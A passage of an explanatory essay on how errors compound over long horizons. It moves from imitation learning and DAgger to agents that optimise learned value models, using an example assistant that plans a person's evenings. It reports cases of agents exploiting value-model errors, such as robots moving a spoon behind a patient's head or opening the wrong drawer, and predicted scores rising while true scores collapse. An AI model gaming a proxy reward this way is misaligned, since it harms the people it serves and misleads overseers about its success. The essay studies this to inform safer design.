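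If the probability of returning is 0.1 at each step, each spell outside lasts ten steps on average. The share of time outside settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 9%, so the total time outside grows in proportion to T. Being able to return can matter more than rarely leaving. A copy that makes a tenth as many mistakes but never returns spends 368 of 1,000 steps outside, about four times as many as the copy that makes more mistakes but can return.

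### Recoverability

Whether it is possible to recover from a mistake depends partly on the world. Recoverability, written u, measures how many points one wrong action loses in total if the expert makes every decision after it, so a small u means that mistakes are easy to repair. A dull film might lose Ana 0.2 points and have no later effect. A quarrel with her friends might lose her five points, because Marta would need about a week to patch things up.

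Ross and colleagues prove that the loss is at most uTε if ε is the error rate in the situations that the *copy* brings about. Imagine a series of years in which the copy chooses for the first k evenings and Marta chooses for the rest. When k is 0, Ana has Marta's year, and when k is 365, she has the copy's. Raising k by one gives the copy one more evening. If it chooses differently from Marta that evening, Ana loses at most u, because Marta takes over the next day. The expected number of these disagreements over all 365 steps is Tε, so the total loss is at most uTε.

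With an error rate of 1%, Ana loses at most 3.65 over the year if u is 1, and at most about 18 if u is 5. If a single mistake could spoil the whole year, u would be 365 and the bound would again be 1,332. A small u therefore removes one of the two factors of T from the bound.

Developers can measure the copy's error rate on Marta's evenings, but ε in the bound is its error rate on its own evenings. If Marta knows exactly how to end a quarrel, u is small, but a copy that has never seen her end one may stay in the quarrel for months.

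The programs that Ross and colleagues trained to play Super Mario Bros. failed in this way. They learned from a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The trained programs sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because the demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck. More demonstrations didn't help. In the racing game, too, recording more laps by the human expert didn't improve the trained program's steering, because her laps were much alike and none showed how to recover from a bad position.

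### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers first train a policy on the expert's demonstrations. Then they let the policy act and ask the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached. They add her answers to the existing data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat, finally keeping the policy that did best in tests. The expert's answers then cover the situations that the learned policies reach, including those they reach only by making mistakes.

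On the race track, where each round added one lap of about 1,000 data points, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. With SMILe, an earlier method that randomly mixes the policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after twenty rounds. In the Mario game, DAgger's policy travelled about 3,000 units on average through stages about 4,250 units long. It did slightly better when the expert took some of the actions in the early rounds. Otherwise, much of the early data showed Mario stuck in one place.

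A third test suggests that DAgger helps less when earlier mistakes have little effect on later decisions. The program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue to the next. Ordinary training, in which the previous letter was always correct, gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. A program that ignored the previous letter reached 82%. Earlier mistakes affected only a small part of what the program saw, so they did little harm and DAgger had little to correct.

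DAgger comes with a guarantee of its own, that the loss is at most uTε plus a constant, but it rests on several assumptions:

- The expert can say what she would do in any situation the learner reaches, however strange.
- Some single policy of the kind being trained does well on all the situations collected over the rounds. In the guarantee, ε is the error of the best such policy. If every available policy is poor there, ε is large and the guarantee is worth little.
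- The training loss is strongly convex, roughly meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. This holds for the simple models in the 2011 experiments but not for neural networks in general.
- The number of rounds is on the order of uT, with unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof needs on the order of u²T² rounds.

The last requirement looks absurd for Ana, since one run is a year of her life and uT is at least in the hundreds. It was evidently too pessimistic for the kart, which needed fifteen rounds of about 1,000 steps each. Even fifteen years would be too long for Ana, though, and she would have to live through the copy's mistakes while Marta commented on them. (The equivalent for a value model is to ask Ana herself about the evenings that the assistant brings about, which a later section takes up.)

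DAgger is still in use. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls it a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

### Is the problem as general as the theorem suggests?

Foster and colleagues showed that the T²ε theorem doesn't imply that copying from recordings alone must do badly over long sequences, although many researchers had read it that way for over a decade. Their result, that regret need grow only in proportion to the horizon, assumes realizability, meaning that one of the policies the training procedure could produce is identical to the expert's.

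The reason is easiest to see when the list of candidate policies is finite and none of them is random. Suppose one candidate would depart from Marta's choices at some point in 1% of years. With a thousand recorded years, the chance that it agreed with all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Candidates that match every recorded year therefore almost never depart from her choices at any point in a year, and at least one candidate does match, because Marta's own policy is on the list. The expected loss is then at most the chance of *any* mistake in the year times the most she can lose, T. This bound has only one factor of T because the chance already covers the whole year.

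This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's theorem because their bound keeps the error rate per evening fixed as the run gets longer, while Foster and colleagues keep the amount of data and the set of candidates fixed. They show that the chance of making any mistake during the run then needn't grow with its length. They also show that when the learner uses one policy for all steps, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on this in general, even if every mistake is easy to repair.

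However, their argument counts data in whole runs. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, the guarantee would limit Ana's loss for the year to about 5 points after 10,000 recorded years. This is only an upper bound, and a robot can collect thousands of short runs fairly quickly, but the guarantee can still require a lot of data even with no extra penalty for long horizons. If the expert, Marta, were inconsistent and sometimes chose at random between activities, the number of recorded years needed could grow with the square of the horizon, whether or not she helped during training.

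Foster and colleagues trained networks to copy an expert that made a simulated figure walk and another that played the Atari game Beamrider. The loss in score, as a share of the expert's score, stayed flat or fell slightly as the tasks got longer. In a third task, closing nested brackets in the right order, the loss increased with length. Longer strings needed a more complex expert, and so a larger set of candidates. The copy always had the same network architecture as the expert, which guaranteed realizability, meaning that the set of candidates included one that matched the expert. The experiments therefore support the theory where this main assumption holds, but they can't show how often it holds elsewhere.

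#### Continuous actions

These theorems count any difference from the expert's action as an error, so they don't cover the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues found for continuous actions. A learner will practically never turn a steering wheel by exactly the same angle as the expert, so its error rate is effectively 100% and the bounds are useless. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this can be the case even when the learner's average deviation from the expert shrinks towards zero as it gets more data.

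The outcome then depends on whether small deviations fade or grow. One proof uses two systems, each of which settles down if left alone. Each has its own expert who keeps it steady, but either expert's way of steering would make the other system unstable. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell which system it is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe but wouldn't imitate the expert, while imitating risks using the wrong way of steering. For a smooth, deterministic policy, the worst-case error then grows by at least 5% a step, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. At 5% a step, a deviation of 0.001 becomes 0.13 after 100 steps. If the system doesn't settle down by itself, the worst-case error can double at every step, whatever method the learner uses.

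In a simulation of the difficult case, doing nothing and steering at random both led to larger errors at first, but over time they did better than every policy the researchers had trained. The example is artificial and was built to be as hard as possible. The growth in errors also depends on the learner not knowing how the system works, since a learner that knew could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

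Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain copying avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are varied enough, for instance because random jolts push the expert off course and she has to correct them. They found that policies also help if they choose at random among several distinct actions, or commit to a "chunk" of several actions at a time. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* gives the usual argument for chunks: a robot that carries out ten actions per decision makes only 100 decisions in 1,000 steps, so it has fewer occasions to react badly to its own drift.

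#### A copy that cannot match the expert

A copy of Marta would choose from a list of activities, so it would avoid the trouble with continuous actions, but it would lack some of the information she uses. Marta rings Ana most days and can hear from her voice when work has gone badly. The copy knows only the weather and how much Ana slept. Two evenings can look the same to the copy but different to Marta, so no policy available to it can reproduce her choices. Theorists call this misspecification, and it violates the assumption that Foster and colleagues rely on.

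*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) focuses on which mistakes a learner should make when it cannot match the expert everywhere. Suppose the copy must either send Ana to a party on some evenings when she is upset or keep her at home on some when she is fine. The party may end in a quarrel that lasts a month, while staying home spoils only that evening. Marta made neither mistake, so her records don't show what follows from either, and the learner has to try different actions and observe the results to find out which is worse. The researchers prove that, under a further condition on the available policies, a fairly efficient method that combines inverse reinforcement learning with local search avoids compounding errors.

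Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the extra factor can return. If even the best available policy differs from the expert's on a share ε of steps, their bound for standard behaviour cloning again contains a term proportional to T²ε, and no amount of data removes it. If the copy cannot reproduce 0.1% of Marta's choices, that term is about 133 for the year, the same as in the original theorem. The extra factor disappears under a stricter measure of the mismatch, which compares the probabilities of whole runs. But a mismatch that looks tiny from one evening to the next may be large by that measure, so changing the measure does not remove the difficulty.

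A faster computer or a better algorithm may not help much either. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies misspecified learners that produce a sequence one item at a time, as language models do. It concludes that, in the worst case, there is little hope of an efficient method that keeps the error substantially below the unavoidable error times a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. The paper leaves open whether access to the expert during training would overcome this limit, and it questions whether its measure of misspecification suits the training of language models.

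Hidden information seems to do more damage when the world is less predictable. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walkers, including a dog and a humanoid, to act from recent observations by copying an expert that could read the simulator's internal state. In their theoretical model, copying is competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning if the same action always has the same effect, because the learner can work out much of what it can't see from what has happened so far. If effects are partly random, imitation cannot remove all of the error. In the experiments, copying did worse relative to reinforcement learning as the researchers added noise to the motors. Ana's moods are presumably closer to the noisy case.

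Each theorem is correct under its own assumptions, and on the evidence so far the disagreement is mostly about which assumptions fit. Long horizons add little difficulty when a program copies another program of the same design. But realizability, the assumption that the learner can represent the policy it copies, is hard to believe when that policy is a person's, so I expect the quadratic bound to be the better warning in that case.

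### Mistakes by language-model agents

Language models now carry out tasks of dozens or hundreds of steps, such as repairing software. Researchers have begun to measure how the models' mistakes develop, but theory lags behind. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed work on such agents and found that only ten of the first 1,419 papers were on why long runs degrade, how reliability scales and how to oversee long-running agents. They consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

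Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measurements in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, a study of 2,518 runs by agents built on several companies' models. For software repair and general computer use, every step was labeled correct or incorrect. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time when the previous step was correct and 40.4% of the time when it was wrong. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

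We can use these rates in the two-state chain if "outside" now means that the agent has just taken a wrong step. In software repair, the agent moves outside with probability 0.030 and returns with probability 0.596, so about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. In computer use, about 11% are. If a wrong step didn't make another more likely, the shares would be 3.0% and 5.3%. By this estimate, errors come in short bursts, and their number grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

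The effect on the task was much worse than that. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs with an identifiable first mistake. The last step was labelled correct in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs. An agent can evidently return to sensible steps without undoing the damage, just as Ana could choose several evenings well after losing her friends, so the number of wrong steps is a poor guide to the loss.

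The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% may also overstate how far one mistake causes the next, because the runs include easy and hard tasks and strong and weak models. On a hard task, two steps in a row are more likely to be wrong even if neither affects the other. Rahman and colleagues do have separate evidence of a causal link. They had two language models judge whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one, and the share judged new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. The two models agreed only moderately well on these judgments. About 43% of the failed runs also had no single turning point, so one fatal early error doesn't explain them.

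Recovery depended heavily on feedback from the environment. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, yet solved only 19% of their tasks. The same kind of mistake does less harm when something reliably flags it, and Ana's assistant has no equivalent of a failing test to show that it has misjudged her.

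Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, also applied DAgger to these agents. A small model and a larger teacher took turns at repairing software, with the small model taking more of the turns as training went on. At every step, the teacher supplied the action it would have taken. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained this way solved 27.3% and 29.8% of a standard set of software problems, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative method. That method also trained the small model on situations it had reached itself, so the gap doesn't measure how much such situations help. The gap probably has more to do with the teacher's turns, which kept early runs from failing before they reached anything worth learning from.

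Both studies measure errors in the agent's actions. Rahman and colleagues' annotators marked a step as wrong if it took the agent away from any path to a solution, given what it knew at the time, and Li and colleagues' teacher supplied actions to copy. In each case the goal was fixed in advance and a test could check whether the agent had reached it. An agent that perfectly understood what its user wanted could still make all of these mistakes, so the rates don't directly show how errors in r̂ would grow.

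## Does the imitation-learning result hold for an agent that follows a value model?

Only part of the result holds. The T²ε theorem is about a copy of Marta that strays into unfamiliar evenings by accident and then chooses badly because it has no examples to follow. Ana's assistant plans the sequence of activities with the highest score under r̂, so it gets into and out of unfamiliar evenings for different reasons than the copy does.

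The assistant errs toward options that r̂ overrates, while a copy's errors have no such direction. Suppose the data included no pottery classes or networking parties, and r̂ scores the class 0.3 too low and the party 0.3 too high. The copy might choose either by mistake. The assistant will probably never book the class, but it will book the party whenever the inflated score beats the alternatives. A copy that has drifted into a run of parties may drift out again, but the assistant will keep booking them as long as r̂ scores them highly, however bored Ana is.

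Marta also doesn't take over after a mistake, although the definition of recoverability assumes that she does. After its first bad party, the assistant makes its next decision using the same r̂ that led to that party. If the assistant can predict the effects of its choices, it can also plan its way to a distant situation it has never been in, whereas a copy would get there only through a long run of accidents. If the first visit does lasting harm, Ana's reaction comes too late to prevent it.

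The assistant has the advantage of replanning every evening from Ana's current situation. Suppose the choir cancels a practice, and Ana goes to the pub instead and quarrels with her friends. Marta's records contain no quarrels, so nobody can say what the copy would do next. The assistant compares plans. An evening spent apologising scores only 0.2, but each of the next nine could then be a dinner with friends, which scores 0.8, for a total of 7.4. Ten evenings alone at the cinema would total 6.0. If r̂ has these scores right, and the assistant correctly predicts that apologies usually work, it sends Ana to apologise, although nobody showed it how to end a quarrel. This ability to correct slips is why the 2εT bound has only one factor of T.

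### Transfer to new circumstances

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, argued that a reward function describes a task more compactly than a policy does and transfers better to new circumstances. A policy mixes what someone wants with facts about how to get it. If Marta sent Ana out every Tuesday because the choir met then, a copy of Marta's policy will keep sending her out on Tuesdays after the choir moves to Thursdays. An assistant that has a score of 0.80 for choir practice and an up-to-date calendar can adjust without any new evidence about Ana.

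The argument assumes that r̂ separates what Ana values from the circumstances in which she enjoyed it. Sixty evenings may not be enough for that. If every recorded choir practice fell on a Tuesday, a function that rewards Tuesdays fits her ratings as well as one that rewards singing. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which Russell later co-authored, illustrates the problem. The researchers fitted reward functions to the true rewards along an expert's runs. In two simple grid worlds, the learned scores differed substantially from the true ones, yet policies trained on either earned almost the same. The paper describes this as luck, and gives an example where a learned function would lead to behaviour worth nothing in a new environment.

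A value model should therefore transfer well when the way to have a good evening changes, as when the choir moves to Thursdays, but it may transfer badly when things that happened to occur together in the data no longer do.

### A bound for scores that are right on average

The 2εT bound requires every score to be within ε of the truth, and developers can't check that. They can estimate the average size of the error over data like their own, so ε will mean that average from here on.

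The average is more useful the more closely the assistant's evenings resemble the data. We write d(s, a) for the share of the training data in which the situation is s and the activity is a, and d_π(s, a) for the expected share of the T evenings on which a policy π produces the same combination. The policy's coverage ratio C is the largest value of d_π(s, a)/d(s, a) over all combinations. For example, if Ana is tired and the policy sends her dancing on 6% of evenings, and this combination makes up 2% of the data, its ratio is 3.

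The bound on the forecast error for a single policy takes three steps:

1. The forecast error is at most T times the average size of the score error on the policy's own evenings.
2. The policy meets no combination more than C times as often as the data did. The average on its own evenings is therefore at most C times the average over the data, or Cε.
3. The forecast error is therefore at most TεC.

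Let C_best be the coverage ratio of the best available policy and C_agent that of the assistant's policy. The proof of the 2εT bound still works with TεC_best in place of εT in its first line and TεC_agent in its third, which gives:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Tε(C_best + C_agent)

A coverage ratio is never below 1, because a policy can't do everything less often than it was done in the data. If both ratios equal 1, the bound is 2εT again. If either policy does something that never appears in the data, its ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

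#### An error in a thousandth of the data

Suppose one kind of party makes up 0.1% of the evenings in the data. It is worth 0 to Ana, but r̂ scores it 1, and r̂ scores every other activity correctly. The average error over the data is only 0.001, so r̂ looks very accurate. Such a party is available one evening in five, and the assistant books it every time because no other activity scores as high. The assistant therefore books these parties on 20% of its evenings, 200 times their share in the data, and the average error on its own evenings is 0.2.

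The table shows how the error in the year's forecast depends on the share of evenings that the assistant spends at these parties.

| Share of the assistant's evenings | Ratio to the share in the data | Average error | Forecast error over 365 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.01 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.2 | 73 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 365 |

If Ana would otherwise have gone to choir practice, worth 0.80, she loses 58.4 points over the year at a share of 20%. The bound on this loss is about 75 points. The assistant's policy contributes 73 (365 × 0.001 × 200), and the best policy, choir practice every evening, contributes another 1.8 if choir practice made up a fifth of the data in every kind of situation. Using the average error of 0.001 in the 2εT formula would have given a maximum loss of 0.73 points.

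Testing r̂ on more evenings from the same source would probably not reveal the problem. Sixty evenings have a 94% chance of including none of these parties, and even a thousand have a 37% chance.

The difficulty remains even if someone with good judgment chose the evenings. If Marta had picked sixty evenings that were nearly the best, C_best would be close to 1, but the evenings she avoided would be missing from the record, so C_agent could be very large. Foster and colleagues' argument implies that a copy that agrees with Marta throughout enough recorded years will rarely end up in evenings she wouldn't have brought about. A value model r̂ that matches every recorded score gives no such assurance, because the assistant looks for the highest predicted score among all evenings, including those missing from the record.

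The bound can also be far too pessimistic. It multiplies the whole average error by the worst ratio, even if r̂ is perfect for the activity with that ratio. A value model can extrapolate correctly, and Ana may then enjoy a hundred evenings of a kind that nobody recorded.

### Does the loss grow with the square of the horizon?

T appears only once in the new bound, but C_agent may also grow with T. Suppose the assistant can't get Ana invited to the overrated parties. Each evening there is a 1% chance that an invitation turns up, and from that night on she can go every night. The assistant always accepts. This is the chain from the previous section in which the copy never returns. On average, Ana spends about 4 of the first 30 evenings at parties, and about 268 evenings over the whole year. The year is about twelve times as long as the first 30 evenings but has more than sixty times as many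 bad evenings, so the imitation-learning pattern holds here.

If the assistant knows how to get the invitations, it gets them at once. Ana then has 30 bad evenings out of 30, or 365 out of 365. Her loss is proportional to T, so the errors do not compound in the strict sense, but she is worse off at every horizon than when the invitations came by chance.

Planning can also make regret grow suddenly as the horizon lengthens. Suppose a sailing club admits members after a course of 20 evenings, each worth 0.3 to Ana. Evenings at the club are truly worth 0.6, but 1 under r̂. Her alternative is choir practice, worth 0.8 an evening. Under r̂, the course loses 10 points (20 × 0.5) and each evening at the club gains 0.2, so the assistant enrols her only if more than 50 evenings remain after the course. With a horizon of 60 evenings, she stays in the choir and loses nothing. With 120 she loses 30 points,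 and with 365 she loses 79. Since ε is 0.4, the regret never exceeds 2εT, but it jumps from zero to about 20 as the horizon passes 70. A longer horizon can lead the assistant to accept a larger initial loss for a reward that doesn't exist. An agent that copies a person's behaviour has no such threshold, because it doesn't plan.

### Experiments with frozen value models

Researchers can test a value model's robustness by freezing it (no longer updating it) and then training an agent to maximise its scores. The early tests used video games and simulated robots, for which the researchers knew the true scores.

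The standard method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was to show people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and train a network to give the preferred clip a higher total score. New comparisons normally arrived throughout training. In one variation, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start from a program that knew the true score, so human error played no part. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The failure shows only over a whole game, because no single moment of the volley is a mistake. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the changing mix of situations that the agent met as it learned, which they thought left the network capturing only part of the true reward. The runs were also long, because the researchers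 had hidden the ends of games from the agent, making play one continuous episode.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested the idea more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games with demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, again mostly made by a program. They then froze the value model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had learned alongside their value model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its predicted score rose while its true score collapsed.

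These value models had seemed fairly good. The total rewards they assigned generally tracked the true score over stretches of 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps, and in some games the agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. The comparisons covered less than 1% of an agent's experience, so the value models had to extrapolate for almost all of it.

The same study gives a rough idea of how following a value model compares with copying. When new comparisons kept arriving, agents that followed a value model beat agents trained only on the demonstrations in seven of the nine games. The clearest exception was Private Eye, where learning from comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the researchers also used the demonstrations to create extra comparisons. The value-following agents had also started from the demonstrations, so the results compare copying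 alone with copying followed by training on a value model.

#### High accuracy and low success

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a good test result guarantees little about a value model. For each of several tasks, they fitted value models to 52,326 comparisons labelled according to the true score. They then trained one set of simulated robots on the learned scores and another on the true scores.

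| Task | Comparisons ranked correctly in tests | Success with learned scores | Success with true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The value models gave the unsuccessful robots higher totals than the successful ones, so the scores were at fault. In the feeding task, almost all the recorded runs brought the spoon to the patient's mouth from the front. The value model learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance to the mouth. That distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the model encouraged the robot to move the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to correlate with slightly higher scores in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

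Tien and colleagues also measured how far the value models were from the truth, both on the recorded situations and on those the trained policies brought about. They used a distance that is 0 when two reward functions are equivalent. In one comparison, a larger network was slightly closer to the truth than a small one on the recorded situations (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the situations its own policy brought about (0.71 against 0.60). This distance is not the same as an average score error, but the pattern is what we would expect from a high coverage ratio.

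As the number of training comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, the success rate in feeding rose from 6% to 60%, but in scratching it never exceeded about 1%. The value models generally failed, but the one for a simulated cheetah became roughly right with more comparisons, probably because the true score depended almost entirely on forward speed.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze value models for the cheetah and trained new agents on them from scratch. When the original agent practised for longer between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse. This is probably because a skilled agent produces mostly good runs to compare, so the value model learns little about the range between bad and good behaviour, and a new agent starts by behaving badly. In a small world of two rooms, value models sometimes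 gave the highest scores to places in the room that the original agent rarely visited. Some new agents did better than the original, and almost as many earned close to nothing.

#### Robots that open the wrong drawer

The most recent test, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used a much larger value model called Robometer, which estimates from camera images whether a robot has done what it was told. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Over five runs of training on Robometer's scores, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. Training on the true outcome raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. When the researchers moved the policies to a physical robot, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 24% after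 training on Robometer's scores, 10% after training on the true outcome and 8% with no further training.

Robometer passed the usual checks. The robot improved, and Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. That figure was high because most failures were feeble attempts, which are easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. Its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Training makes a behaviour more common if it scores higher than the behaviour it can replace, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common and replaced feeble attempts. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three block arrangements would cause problems in a stacking task. In that arrangement, training on Robometer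 raised the rate of stacking the wrong block from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the rate fell to zero.

The robot already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts before training, and training made this 1.8 times as common, so it did harm without discovering anything new. The attempts may still have been unlike Robometer's own training data. Even so, a copier that is accurate in familiar situations is safe while it stays in them, but an agent that follows a value model can do damage just by repeating the overrated part of its existing behaviour more often.

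These experiments all compare training methods, and none shows how the loss changes with the length of a run. The claims about how the loss grows with T therefore rest on the theory.

### Which parts of the imitation result carry over?

The formula T²ε does not hold for an agent that follows a value model. Its proof relies on the copy behaving exactly as Marta would until its first mistake, but the assistant may depart from her choices on the first evening. The formula also fails as a rough guide if ε is the average score error over the data. Suppose the overrated party with a true value of 0 is on offer every evening, and again makes up 0.1% of the data. T²ε is then 0.9 for a month and 133 for a year, as it was for a copy with one mistake in a thousand evenings. But the assistant books the party every time, so Ana would lose 24 points in the month and 292 in the year. With a value model,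 a tiny average error can allow almost the largest possible loss from the start.

The warning behind the formula does still apply. A policy that is accurate on recorded situations may do poorly in the situations it brings about, and the experiments suggest that the gap can be large. Missing information also harms both kinds of agent. In one version of the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4% when Tien and colleagues hid the food from the value model. A robot trained on the true score succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. Success depended on whether the value model had the information, much as a copy of Marta does worse because it can't hear Ana's voice on the phone.

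DAgger's remedy is to collect answers about situations that the learner itself reaches, and it is less clear how far this carries over. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only when they froze the value model, and concluded that continuing feedback was effective in Atari games. Tien and colleagues tried something similar on a robot task. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons involving ten runs of the latest policy, then briefly retrained the value model and the policy. The robot still did badly, even though the value model continued to do well in tests.

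Which comparisons developers collect may matter as much as when they collect them. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) corrected hand-written reward functions using comparisons between runs of the optimised policy and runs of a reference policy. They found that this took substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch, and argue that correcting the scores of only a few transitions may be enough to restore good behaviour. In Ana's case, correcting the score of one party that makes up 0.1% of the data would save her 58 points a year, but somebody would first have to notice that the party's score was wrong.

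## Why does repeated optimisation find the value model's mistakes?

An activity can score highest because it is good or because r̂ overrates it. The activities Ana's assistant picks are therefore overrated on average, even if r̂'s errors average to zero across everything she could do.

### The best of ten scores

Suppose ten activities from a large pool happen to be available each evening, and the assistant books the one with the highest score. True values in the pool are normally distributed, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors in r̂ have the same distribution and are independent of the true values.

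1. The highest of ten independent draws from this distribution averages 1.54. An assistant with perfect knowledge would therefore give Ana 1.54 an evening.
2. A score is the sum of a true value and an error, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of ten scores averages 2.18 (1.54 × 1.41).
3. Because true values and errors have the same distribution, each makes up half of any given score on average. The chosen activity is truly worth 1.09, and r̂ overrates it by 1.09.

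Over 365 evenings, the assistant forecasts a total of 794. Ana gets 397 but could have had 562, so the forecast error is 397 and the regret is 165. Suppose the average activity is worth 0.50 on her usual scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then the assistant forecasts 0.72 an evening, Ana gets 0.61, and the best activity available would have given her 0.65.

In a programme fixed in advance, the errors would mostly cancel out, and their sum would have a standard deviation of only 19. Selection makes the errors have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to T rather than the square root of T.

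The share of a selected score that reflects true value depends on how large the errors are. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this share as the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the variances of the true values and the errors. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, the share would be 80%, and the chosen activity would score 1.72 but be worth 1.38. Developers who know the share can correct the forecast by multiplying every score by it. But this doesn't change the ranking, so the assistant makes the same choices and Ana's regret stays the same.

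When r̂ is less reliable for some activities than for others, the ranking itself is distorted, and choosing the highest score favours the activities with the least reliable scores. Suppose r̂ scores nine of the ten activities perfectly, but the tenth is something Ana has hardly tried, and the error in its score has a standard deviation of 2. Its true value comes from the same distribution as the others, so it is the best choice on 10% of evenings, but the assistant books it on about 26%.

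As in the earlier example with two activities, errors that stay fixed all year don't change the expected totals but make the outcome much less certain. If the same ten activities were available every evening, Ana's actual total would typically be about 300 points above or below 397, rather than about 16.

### Rare but very large errors

When the errors are normally distributed, Ana benefits from a wider choice even though the forecast gets worse. A wider choice can remove that benefit entirely if the errors are usually zero but occasionally enormous. Suppose r̂ is exactly right about 99% of activities and far too high about the other 1%, by amounts so large and so varied that the activity with the largest error always has the highest estimate. If any of these overrated activities is available, the assistant books one whose true value is only average.

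| Activities available | True value with perfect knowledge | Top score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | True value, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With ten activities, the value model with rare errors is the better of the two. Its results peak at between 20 and 30 activities and then decline, because the assistant becomes less likely to avoid every error. With a thousand activities, the assistant almost always finds an error, and Ana would do as well if the assistant chose at random. Someone who tested both value models on a few dozen activities would therefore choose the wrong one for an assistant that searches through thousands.

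The difference lies in the tails of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. A tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for a power law. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about an agent that accepts only options scoring above some threshold, when errors are independent of true values. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have heavy tails, and sufficiently heavier ones than the true values, the expected true value falls back to the average over all options, because an extreme score is then almost always the result of a single extreme error.

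*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for how selective an agent should be. If errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true values, and the correlation between score and true value is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That limit is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Picking one activity in ten would require a correlation of about 0.995. If the errors were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 would leave the scores informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. Developers can therefore learn little from the correlation they measure on ordinary data about how far to trust the highest scores.

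#### Errors that depend on the true value

In practice, r̂ may overrate bad activities more than good ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow for such a correlation between true values and errors. When the two are jointly normal and true values vary more than errors, selecting higher scores still raises the true value without limit, whatever the correlation. As scores rise, a slightly higher score becomes a weaker guide to which activity is better, but the top-scoring activities as a group are still very good. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

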